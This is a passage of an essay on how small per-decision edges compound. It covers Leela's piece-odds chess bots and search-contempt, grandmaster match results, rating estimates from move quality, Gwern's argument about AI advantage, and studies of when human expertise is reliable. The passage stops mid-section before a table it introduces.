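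In chess programming, "contempt" is the assumption that the opponent is weaker and will err. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* recounts how volunteers used it to build special versions of Leela that play handicap games on Lichess. For the first year they only adjusted the ordinary engine's contempt setting, which worked tolerably with a knight missing but poorly with larger handicaps. Leela Chess Zero, the project behind Leela, wrote in its 2024 announcement *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* that the ordinary networks seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board and overlooked the weaknesses that their absence caused.

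The volunteers then trained new networks on handicap games, in which a Leela network starts with a piece missing against a network that imitates human play. The two never switch colours, so the network in training learns strong play for one side and human play for the other. It can then look for moves that people tend to answer badly. Because the volunteers started from a network that already played very well, between 100,000 and 500,000 games were enough. Kaufman thinks training from scratch would take millions.

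The resulting bots avoid exchanges wherever they can, which counters the plan that worked for titotal. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) argues that avoiding exchanges is sound against any opponent, human or not, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

Thinking longer remained a problem, because a longer search also finds better replies for the opponent and so refutes the engine's own traps. The engine then goes back to playing as if the human were perfect. The developers had to limit the bots to examining a small number of positions (nodes) before each move: about 800 at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

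Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found a way round this. His method treats the two sides differently. For its own moves, the engine searches in the normal way, giving more attention to whatever looks best. For the opponent's moves it does the same only until it has examined a position a set number of times. After that it freezes the proportions:

chance of considering reply a = visits to a at the freeze / total visits at the freeze

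If the limit is ten visits and the engine has visited three replies six, three and one times, it keeps sampling them in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Even if further search shows that the third reply refutes the engine's move, the engine still assigns only a one-in-ten chance that the human will find it. More search therefore improves the engine's own play without making its simulated opponent less fallible.

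Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Using 25 times as much computing made the results worse with ordinary search, but raised the share of wins by 24 percentage points with a better model of the opponent. Even in chess, more computing does not reliably improve results if the program searches with a poor model of its opponent. When the developers added search contempt to the bots in early 2025, the bots' ratings against people online rose by about 150 points.

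Expecting mistakes leads the engine to choose objectively worse moves. Joshi also had it play against itself at normal chess with different freezing limits. With a very high limit, which amounts to ordinary search, most games were draws. With a limit between five and eight, only about half were, because both sides were gambling on errors. Gambling is less risky for an engine that starts a queen down, because it is already losing.

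### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Joshi notes that before 2023, even the top engines couldn't consistently beat players above 2000 in handicap games. Komodo Dragon, then one of the strongest engines, had the best record at knight odds in longer games against grandmasters, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares this with an unofficial match in which a specially trained Leela network started a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move, and Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Komodo scored 33% and Leela 83%, a difference of about 400 rating points if their opponents were equally strong.

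According to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, a discussion from December 2024, no human had yet drawn or won a match against Leela's knight-odds bot at any time control. An anonymous Israeli grandmaster had come closest, losing 5.5–4.5 with 20 minutes plus five seconds a move.

The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin did better in January 2025, winning two games, losing one and drawing five at a classical time limit, the slow kind used in serious tournaments. He had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for its 1997 match against Kasparov and had already played handicap matches against the engines Rybka and Komodo, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025). Leela was taking only about a second per move, according to Kaufman's reports in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). After the first day the team raised Leela's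 limit from 20,000 nodes to 30,000, and Leela won the rest of the match by a point, though Kaufman acknowledges that this may have been a coincidence.

The world's best players lost badly in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. The table gives the main results from games with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move.

| Human side | Handicap | Leela's points | Human points |
|---|---|---|---|
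| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 14 | 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Players in the world top 50, February to late 2025 (mostly this time limit) | Rook | 44.5 | 14.5 |

Nakamura won his first game at knight odds but later lost ten in a row. He had planned to play only three games but kept going in the hope of a second win. His 12.5% score was still a good result. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that other top-50 players had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of LeelaKnightOdds, with no wins.

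The rook helped Nakamura less than he expected. His scores correspond to rating deficits of about 340 points at knight odds and 130 at rook odds, so the rook was worth roughly 200 points more to him than the knight. That difference is probably slightly too high, because he had White in eight of the fourteen games at rook odds, and White's advantage in handicap games is about 100 points according to Leela Chess Zero. However, the bot's hardware was upgraded between the matches, which would bias the estimate downward.

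### Rook odds with time to think

When strong players lose blitz games to an engine, it is unclear whether they were outplayed or rushed. A tournament at the Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025 gave 19 strong players 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Their opponent, Leela, ran on home computers and moved at blitz speed while playing up to 12 games at once on a single graphics chip. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the results.

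The players used real boards and entered moves on a computer only when they were ready, which limited accidental moves. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. A score of 71% against that average gives a performance rating of 2321, slightly above the rating FIDE requires for its Master title.

Against opponents rated above about 2150, Leela's performance was higher still, at 2417. The event report attributes this to draws. Leela's calculations assume an opponent strong enough to hold it to an even score at the given odds, so when the opening goes badly it often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept, but stronger ones tend to play on and sometimes lose. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23, and ratings tend to lag behind the real strength of improving young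 players. Leela's true performance was therefore probably somewhat better than 2321.

In all five human wins, the human's accuracy was at least 97%. Lichess scores accuracy from 0 to 100 based on how far each move lowers a player's winning chances, as estimated by Stockfish. According to the event report, beating Leela with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. But the winners' high scores are partly built into the measure, since the winning chances of a player who starts in a winning position and keeps it never fall by much. The losers' scores are more informative. Some were above 90%, so these players made few errors by ordinary standards, but Leela kept the position complicated until those errors had lost them the extra rook.

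### An exchange rate between pieces and rating points

From this event and earlier games, Kaufman's team estimated the ratings at which people break even in classical chess: about 2400 for rook odds and about 2600 for knight odds. At even material the best engines are about a thousand points above the best human players, so a round figure for them is 3800. Subtracting the break-even ratings gives a price for each piece:

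knight: 3800 − 2600 = 1200 points

rook: 3800 − 2400 = 1400 points

So an engine that gives up a knight drops from far above the world champion to the level of a strong grandmaster. The figure for the knight is fairly close to Kaufman's older estimate of 1000 points near master level.

Both estimates could easily be wrong by a few hundred rating points. The figure of 3800 relies on a chain of weaker programs to link human and engine ratings. It also applies to engines that search for minutes on ordinary positions, while Leela moved within seconds and used a network trained for handicap games. Nobody has measured how strong that version of Leela would be with all its pieces.

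The estimate of the break-even rating for a knight depends on very few slow games. The Jerusalem event included only two at knight odds. Leela won both, one against the highest-rated player in the field. Benjamin was rated around 2470, so Leela's narrow loss to him corresponds to a performance of about 2425. To reach 2600, the bot must have gained about 175 points since then. That is plausible, because search contempt came into use a month later and added about 150 points online, but the gain is inferred rather than measured directly.

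Each further piece removed weakens the engine by less. Playing without both knights in Jerusalem, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. A computer crash caused one of the draws, and most of the opponents were 12 or 13 years old. Kaufman's team suspects that adults would break even at around 2000. On that estimate, removing the second knight lowers the engine's rating by about 600 points, half as much as removing the first. This fits Kaufman's rule, because the player who breaks even against two missing knights is weaker and makes less of each extra piece. For the bot that plays with larger handicaps, the team's rule of thumb is even lower, about 70 points for each pawn's worth of material.

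The ordinary piece values are also a poor guide to handicaps. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, the team now values a missing knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. A rook is worth 5 in an endgame but less at the start, for the reason titotal discovered by losing about 20 games in a row.

### What thinking time changes

Leela plays quickly at every time limit, so extra time helps only the human. At rook odds, its performance rating was 2909 in blitz against the top-50 players and 2321 in the classical games in Jerusalem. According to the event report, the difference is about 600 points, compared with usual estimates of around 500 for ordinary chess, which suggests that time matters more in handicap games.

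The comparison doesn't quite support that inference. The blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, while the Jerusalem field averaged 2166, and Leela performs better against stronger opposition. If we count only the stronger Jerusalem players, the gap shrinks to about 490 points (2909 − 2417), which is no more than usual.

People play worse when they have less time, so a player needs a higher rating in blitz to reach the level of play at which a rook is enough. The blitz result therefore doesn't mean that a rook is worth 500 points less in blitz. According to the Jerusalem report, players would need about 100 more rating points if the main time allowance fell from 90 minutes to 45, and the same increase for Fischer Random positions, where they can't rely on openings they know.

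In bullet chess, where each player has about a minute, even an extra queen may not be enough to beat an engine. According to Kaufman's posts in the Benjamin thread, Leela playing without its queen won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against opponents with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. Nakamura drew a bullet match at the same odds. Kaufman added that the best players could win such matches if they had one more second per move or one more minute at the start.

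How much a person gains from extra time is partly guesswork. Kaufman suggested that Nakamura would be level at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Another participant in Kaufman's thread, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, objected that the extra time would have to make Nakamura 338 points stronger, which seemed far too much.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, rejects fast games as evidence. In a discussion titled *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), he argued that people overlook things at such speeds and that serious tests need at least half an hour per player. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster in blitz plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with 30 minutes plus ten seconds a move. If so, the blitz results are still useful, but the human players were much weaker in those games than their names suggest.

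### The challenges of 2026

That discussion was about a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player to come out ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela would play without its queen, and its opponent without a knight. With three minutes each and no added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, and Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

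Nine International Masters and several grandmasters played more than 400 games of the slower version. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, lost on his first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The next best was Felix Xie, an International Master, who lost 32–25. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that nobody else came close to an even score. Leela's performance rating at the slower time limit was 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale.

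According to the same account, the bot had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. The bot often blocked the position so that players could make progress only by giving back material, and many failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead. Xiong credited his success partly to having played many one-minute games against the queen-odds bot.

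On 21 March 2026 Kaufman opened a similar challenge in which Leela played without both knights. The prize would go to the first player with a positive score and at least ten wins in games with three minutes per player and no added time. He thought the winner would probably need to be a grandmaster rated above 2700 or a blitz player of that standard. Kacper Drozdowski, an International Master, had already beaten this bot convincingly in test games with an extra second per move, though he hadn't done so in the queen-for-knight challenge.

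### A million online games and who plays them

By 6 December 2025 the handicap bots had played just over a million games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots results from the bot that plays with two or more pieces missing, broken down by handicap, time limit and the human's rating. It shows why these games need careful interpretation, even though there are far more of them than in a handful of matches.

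The author's own results were somewhat better than the graphs predicted, and several habits of online players could explain this. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing carry on out of curiosity, so the data contain too many losses. Leela moves fast, and its opponents tend to speed up too, so they play below their ratings. A reader added that people resign early because the games are unrated and the bot always accepts a rematch.

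Some groups of games are also too small or too uneven to be reliable. One person who played more than a thousand games accounts for a spike in the results at the handicap of a queen and both rooks. At the smallest handicaps, too few strong players took part to show where people start to win, so the break-even rating there comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The author guesses that all the estimated break-even ratings are a couple of hundred points too high.

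Even a specially trained engine loses when the handicap is large. A reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess tried the bot, Leela, with both its bishops and both its knights removed, and won after about nine games and 40 minutes. Leela had only its queen and rooks left to attack with, and once the reader had exchanged one of these, they could check every threat before moving. A player of the same strength would probably do worse against an engine that had given up as much material by the usual point count but kept more pieces.

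### Stones in Go

Handicap stones in Go give the weaker player several extra moves, so the stronger player has to catch up in territory rather than play with fewer pieces. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the best players in the world, and won.

A single game can't establish a break-even handicap, but this one is consistent with the revised estimate of three or four stones between the best humans and perfect play. The chess results suggest caution about treating that estimate as a limit on how many stones any future program could give a professional. A program that chooses its moves to exploit human mistakes might be able to give more stones than one that only plays correctly, since correct moves aren't chosen to be hard for people to answer.

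### How the limit moved

The clearest sign of how much exploiting mistakes helps comes from comparing titotal's games against Stockfish with the strength of the early queen-odds bot. On Lichess, titotal was rated 1600 in rapid games, which last roughly 10 to 25 minutes per player. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first version of the bot at about 1800 on the same scale. The Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of 24% against that version, whereas Stockfish, also playing without its queen, had lost nine games out of ten to titotal. By the end of 2024 the bot was performing at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit, which lowers titotal's expected score to 9% or less.

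The smaller handicaps changed in the same way. According to *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, the bot's makers once expected it to be fairly matched at knight odds against players with Lichess blitz ratings around 2400. By July 2025 it was beating such players heavily while starting without either knight.

In 2023, titotal was therefore mostly measuring a limit of Stockfish, which its developers had built to win from even positions. The more general claim, that some handicaps are too large for any skill to overcome, has held up well. Xiong beat the bot with an extra queen against its extra knight, and masters with an extra rook and enough time are competitive against it. A beginner needed two extra bishops and two extra knights.

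An engine that starts a whole piece down has a lost position, and it would lose every game against a perfect opponent, however skilled it was. It can recover only if its opponent makes mistakes. Better engines can make those mistakes more likely, which has gained them hundreds of rating points in about two years, but the handicap they can overcome still depends on how many mistakes a human opponent will make in the time available.

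## How small differences per move become a won game

Researchers can measure people's mistakes by having a chess engine grade each move. The engine evaluates the position after its own preferred move and after the person's move, and the difference is the person's loss, usually measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives an example in which Black's move loses 19 centipawns. Researchers can then average the losses over many moves. A cruder measure is the share of moves that match the engine's first choice.

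Losing a pawn affects the expected result much more in a level game than when a player is far ahead. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, compared engine evaluations with final results in about 10,000 tournament games. On the curve they fitted, losing a pawn from a level position lowers a player's expected score by about 18 percentage points, while losing one when five pawns ahead lowers it by only two. This is why Lichess grades moves by winning chances, as in the accuracy scores from the Jerusalem tournament. According to *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), Lichess calls a move an inaccuracy if it lowers the winning chance by 10 to 20 percentage points, a mistake if by 20 to 30, and a blunder if by more than 30.

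Human annotators often disagree with the engine about which moves are inaccuracies, sometimes for sound practical reasons. The engine grades a move by how much it hurts a player's chances against a very strong opponent. Leela's handicap bots, for example, beat people with moves that an engine grading this way would mark down.

### Ratings from moves alone

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, worked out how to estimate a player's rating without looking at results. They collected games between players whose ratings were close to a round number, such as 1600 or 2700, and had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in each position. Their model treats a player as someone who picks moves at random, but picks worse moves less often:

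y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

p = p₀^(1/y)

Here p₀ is the chance of playing the best move, p is the chance of playing some other move, and δ is how much worse that other move is. The model scales δ down when one side is already ahead. A player with a small s notices small differences between moves, and a player with a large c rarely plays a very bad one.

In a level position with only two reasonable moves, the model fitted to players rated 2700 gives the better move a 68% chance of being played if the other is a tenth of a pawn worse, and an 89% chance if it is a whole pawn worse. For players rated 1600, the figures are 63% and 79%. The gap between the two groups on any single choice is therefore modest, and measurements from real games look similar.

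| Players' rating | Moves matching Rybka's first choice | Average loss per move, in scaled pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 (club player) | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2200 (master) | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2600 (grandmaster) | 54.2% | 0.064 |
| 2700 (world elite) | 56.3% | 0.056 |

Players rated 2700 choose the engine's move only about 13 more times in a hundred than club players do, and they lose 0.08 pawns less per move. Yet under the Elo formula, a club player's expected score against them is about one point in 560 games. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, puts the number of important decisions at about 30 a game. Over 30 decisions, a difference of 0.08 pawns adds up to 2.4 pawns, most of the value of a knight.

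Regan also turns the relationship around, so that moves give a rating:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average loss per move

By this formula, 100 rating points correspond to 0.0065 pawns a move. The formula is a reasonable guide to strong human players but of little use for perfect play. It gives a player who lost nothing a rating of 3571, which is lower than the ratings of today's best engines. Regan fitted the line only to players rated between 2200 and 2700, and Rybka itself played at roughly 2650 to 2700 at the depth he used, so the method could count a better move than Rybka's as an error.

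The method rates Paul Morphy at 2344 for his 59 most important games, from the mid-nineteenth century, and José Raúl Capablanca at 2936 for the New York tournament of 1927. Ratings for single events are imprecise. Bobby Fischer's rating for the 1972 world championship match, based on 680 graded moves, is 2650, with a 95% range from about 2430 to 2870. With 52,000 moves from elite tournaments, the method comes within 18 points of the players' average official rating. Moves still accumulate much faster than results, and *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) proposes a system that updates ratings using both results and the quality of moves.

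### Tournament play since 1890

Engine grading can be used to compare players who lived a century apart. In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (2020), Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners graded 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 games that world champions and their opponents played between 1890 and 2014. Players improved until their mid-thirties and then levelled off. Those born later chose the best move more often than earlier players had at the same age. Sunde cautions in LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020) that players who decline tend to stop competing, so the real drop after about 50 is probably steeper than it appears in the data.

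Strittmatter and colleagues used Stockfish 8 as their benchmark, according to Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020), which also quotes their finding that improvement sped up in the 1990s. That was when strong chess programs reached home computers. In *Computers and chess masters* (2024), Bilalić, Graf and Vaci graded 11.6 million decisions from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors. They found that the top players improved by only about 2% between the mid-1990s and 2010, whereas Strittmatter and colleagues had found an improvement of over 8% in the share of best moves. Bilalić and colleagues think the difference may come from the earlier study's narrow focus on world champions.

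If these are percentage points, even the smaller gain matters, since two points separate players rated 2600 from players rated 2700 in Regan and Haworth's table. They also found that players with a given rating made errors of about the same size in the late 1970s as in the late 2000s, so the larger number of players above 2700 today seems to reflect better play rather than inflated ratings.

### How a small edge adds up

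A simple model shows how differences this small can decide a contest. Suppose each decision gives the better player an average edge d, with random variation of spread (standard deviation) s. After n independent decisions the average lead is nd. The spread of the lead is only s√n, because random gains and losses partly cancel out. The chance of being ahead is then

P(ahead) = Φ(d√n / s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the edge is 0.02 pawns and the spread is 0.2 pawns, d/s is 0.1. After 40 decisions the average lead is 0.8 pawns with a spread of 1.26, and the better player is ahead 74% of the time.

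| Edge relative to spread (d/s) | 10 decisions | 40 decisions | 160 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 90% | 99.4% |

Making four times as many decisions raises the chance of being ahead as much as doubling the edge does. But a small lead in chess often ends in a draw. If a win takes a lead of 1.5 pawns, the player with the 0.02-pawn edge has that lead 29% of the time after 40 decisions and 75% of the time after 160.

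*Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches* (Ribeiro, Mendes and colleagues, 2013) interprets 73,444 high-level games using a similar model, in which the lead changes at each move by a fixed difference in skill plus noise. Real games depart from this model in several ways. Leads hardly spread out across games during the opening, where players follow well-studied moves. Later they spread out faster than they would with independent random steps, as one would expect if some pairs of players are more unevenly matched than others. Successive swings are also correlated, and very large swings are more common than in a normal distribution. In games that somebody wins, the lead often grows sharply in the last few moves.

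Regan and colleagues found another sign that large errors matter. People score 2 to 3 percentage points less from a given evaluation when it is their own turn to move than when it is their opponent's. This is probably because whoever moves next has the first chance to blunder. The effect is almost absent in games between engines.

### A few borrowed moves

If a few large errors decide most games, a player who avoids only those should do much better. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, tested this with engines. Two equally weak versions of Stockfish played each other, and a helper could choose a limited number of White's moves. The helper was Stockfish at its highest strength setting. In the simplest version, it stepped in only if the expected result after its own move beat the expected result after White's likely moves by more than a threshold.

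The last column below converts the scores for well-chosen moves into Elo points.

| Moves the helper supplies | White's score, random moments | White's score, well-chosen moments | Rating gain, well-chosen moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| 1 | 51% | 67% | about 115 |
| 2 | 53% | 77% | about 205 |
| 3 | 55% | 85% | about 295 |
| 4 | 57% | 91% | about 395 |

One well-chosen move raised the score more than five random ones, which raised it only to 58.5%. Keren describes the returns to additional well-chosen moves as diminishing, which is true in percentage points, since the first adds 16 and the fourth adds six. But in rating points each of the four adds roughly 100, while a random move adds about 10.

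The accumulation formula weights all decisions equally, but in these games most moves offered little to gain and a handful offered a lot. Average loss per move doesn't capture this, so two players with the same average can have very different results if one of them makes errors where they barely affect who wins.

However, the helper also judged at every turn whether to step in, which itself takes a strong engine. A player who could consult an engine four times but had to choose when would presumably gain less. Keren has not yet tested the method on people, who convert good positions into points less reliably than engines do. He suggests subtracting about 8 percentage points for this, which would leave a human cheater with about 83% with four supplied moves.

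### Gwern's compounding argument

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern uses the accumulation of small edges in a broader argument about AI, answering critics such as Ramez Naam, who argues that most interesting problems become much harder as they grow. On this view, a smarter machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, so its rewards would be only slightly greater and the long-term consequences would be small.

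Gwern disputes nearly every step. He argues that slightly better performance can bring a much greater reward when there is a rival. A horse wins a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its routes gains a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few percent. Gwern also argues that agents rarely make just one decision. His example is Carlsen at his peak playing Komodo, perhaps the top chess engine of 2016, which was rated 476 points higher. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, and Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

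The calculation treats the expected score as the chance of winning and so ignores draws. Correcting this strengthens Gwern's case. If Carlsen's 6% came entirely from draws, Komodo would win 88% of the games and lose none. It would then fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, which has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of happening.

In a chess match, repetition cancels out luck, but winning the first game doesn't make the second any easier. In investing, another of Gwern's examples, gains earn further gains. An edge of 1% a year leaves an investor 49% richer than a rival after 40 years, which is substantial but not crushing. Luck also matters for a long time. If the difference between their annual returns has a spread of ten percentage points, d/s is 0.1, and the better investor is ahead after 40 years only about 74% of the time.

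### When an edge stops accumulating

A small edge becomes near-certain victory only when there are many decisions with largely independent errors, the effects of those errors last, and the rival cannot recover or copy. The table starts with an edge of d/s = 0.1 and removes these conditions one at a time, using illustrative numbers.

| Situation | Ahead after 10 decisions | After 40 | After 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
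| All conditions hold | 62% | 74% | 90% |
| Errors are correlated (0.1 between any two decisions) | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| A tenth of the lead fades before each new decision | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| The rival learns, halving the edge every 10 decisions | 59% | 59% | 55% |

With a single decision, the better player comes out ahead only 54% of the time. A government that must decide once whether to enter a war is in roughly that position. Even many decisions may not help if they share a source of error. Someone who makes 160 forecasts that all assume low inflation will get most of them right or most of them wrong. If the correlation between decisions is only 0.1, 160 of them give the better player less of an advantage than ten independent ones would.

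Chess preserves gains unusually well because a captured pawn never comes back. Suppose instead that two shops reset their prices each month and customers mostly forget last month's prices. The better shop would earn a little more on average, but its past gains would fade about as fast as it made new ones, so after a while its chance of being ahead would stop rising.

If the rival learns, the better player's chance of being ahead peaks at about 60% after about 20 decisions, then falls back towards 50%, because the early lead stays the same size while luck keeps accumulating. If the early lead compounded instead, a rival who later copied everything could remain behind.

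People learn from engines. Choi and colleagues, whose research Bilalić and colleagues describe, found that the quality of Go players' moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of a strong free engine appearing in 2017, and by two points in less than two years. In a related study, players who had no access to such an engine while serving in the South Korean army did not improve significantly. In both chess and Go, though, people have closed only a small part of the gap with engines. They can memorise an engine's openings and absorb some of its ideas, but they can't search millions of positions.

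A rival who can run the same engine immediately gains all of its skill. In the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, competitors could consult as many chess programs as they liked, so access to an engine gave nobody an edge. Regan and colleagues estimated from the finalists' moves that they played at a rating of 3106, compared with 2985 for leading engines playing alone in 2007–08. Excluding moves after the sixtieth removes about half of that difference.

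## Which fields reward expertise: studies of human experts

A small edge can add up over many decisions only if more skill gives an edge. It does in chess, but in some professions people with decades of experience judge no better than beginners. Psychologists disagreed for a long time about whether experts deserve their reputation. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the disagreement to which fields they had studied. Researchers who doubted experts had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had mostly studied fields like physics, where the problem doesn't change while someone works on it.

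Shanteau's review sorted occupations by how well experienced people perform in them.

| Performance of experienced people | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, astronomers, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, grain inspectors, livestock judges, soil judges |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
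| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

An auditor, for example, may be reliable on the money that customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

### Two conditions for reliable intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to explain such lists. They came from opposite camps. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and found that it worked. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure of his judgments, but results from the training school showed that they predicted almost nothing. The two expected to disagree and ended up agreeing that intuition is reliable under two conditions:

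1. The surroundings are regular enough to provide valid cues about what is happening or what will happen next.
2. The person has had a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found cues that were not yet in the medical literature, and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

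A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular because the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. They give no data for warfare, and it may well fail the second condition, because few commanders fight enough wars to learn from them.

Weather forecasters get their feedback within a day. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain. In most studies of confidence, people who say they are 90% sure are right only about 70% of the time. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients himself.

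### Formulas against clinicians

Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked how experts can know so much and predict so badly. According to a summary by the psychologist David Hambrick (1998), they concluded that in some fields training improves predictions but experience on the job does not. In some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students did better than novices, but professionals did no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs.

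Part of the explanation is that experts use if-then rules, whereas a formula adds up weighted scores. An admissions officer might consider only applicants with a grade average above 3.0 and a test score above 1200. An applicant with an average of 2.9 and an outstanding test score fails this rule but might do well on a weighted sum. If-then rules also fit past cases too easily. Six facts about an applicant can be paired in 15 ways, so an expert can nearly always find some combination that accounts for a particular success or failure, whether or not it predicts how other applicants will do.

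In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas predicted better in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the experts had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. By Kahneman and Klein's count, formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in eight, and there was no difference in 65. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Their advantage did not depend on how experienced the clinicians were, and it was larger when the clinicians had interview material. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) also found a modest advantage for statistical methods across 67 studies of mental health practitioners.

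Some of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores, which people often fail to do.

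Formulas also beat people in very predictable tasks, such as running airport trains, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. In the clinical studies, the formulas were often wrong, but less often than the clinicians.

A 10% gain is small enough to be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that trained people already perform close to the best possible level in many real tasks. But a weighted sum of a few test scores is a weak method, so 10% is better evidence of the minimum possible improvement in these tasks than of the maximum.

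### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of experts on world events is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which followed forecasts for almost 20 years. Each question had three possible outcomes, and participants rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, according to the Jason Collins blog post *Expert Political judgment*. A question might ask whether a government would lose, hold or gain ground at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Someone with no information could rate all three outcomes equally, so equal ratings are a natural baseline.

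Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers, and infer that such forecasting is "simply impossible". They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody could have forecast the century's wars without knowing details like the sex of those eggs.

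This goes further than the study allows. According to Cato Unbound, formal statistical models made better forecasts than all the human participants, so the available information supported better forecasts than the experts made. The thought experiment also covers a century, much longer than the few years covered by a question about the next election. Cato Unbound adds that such models tend to work well until they suddenly fail, and that nobody really knows how much room for improvement is left.

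### What a flat human curve means for machines

If people with more expertise get no better results, the field may have no headroom. Alternatively, there may be plenty of headroom, and people may lack the data, memory or feedback to use it. An equation from research on judgment helps to separate the two. In simplified form, it is

accuracy = R × G × C

Accuracy here is the correlation between someone's judgments and the outcomes. R is how predictable the outcome is from all the available cues, which Larrick and Feiler describe as the limit on what any judge can achieve over time. G is how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, and C is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting. The table gives invented figures for two fields.

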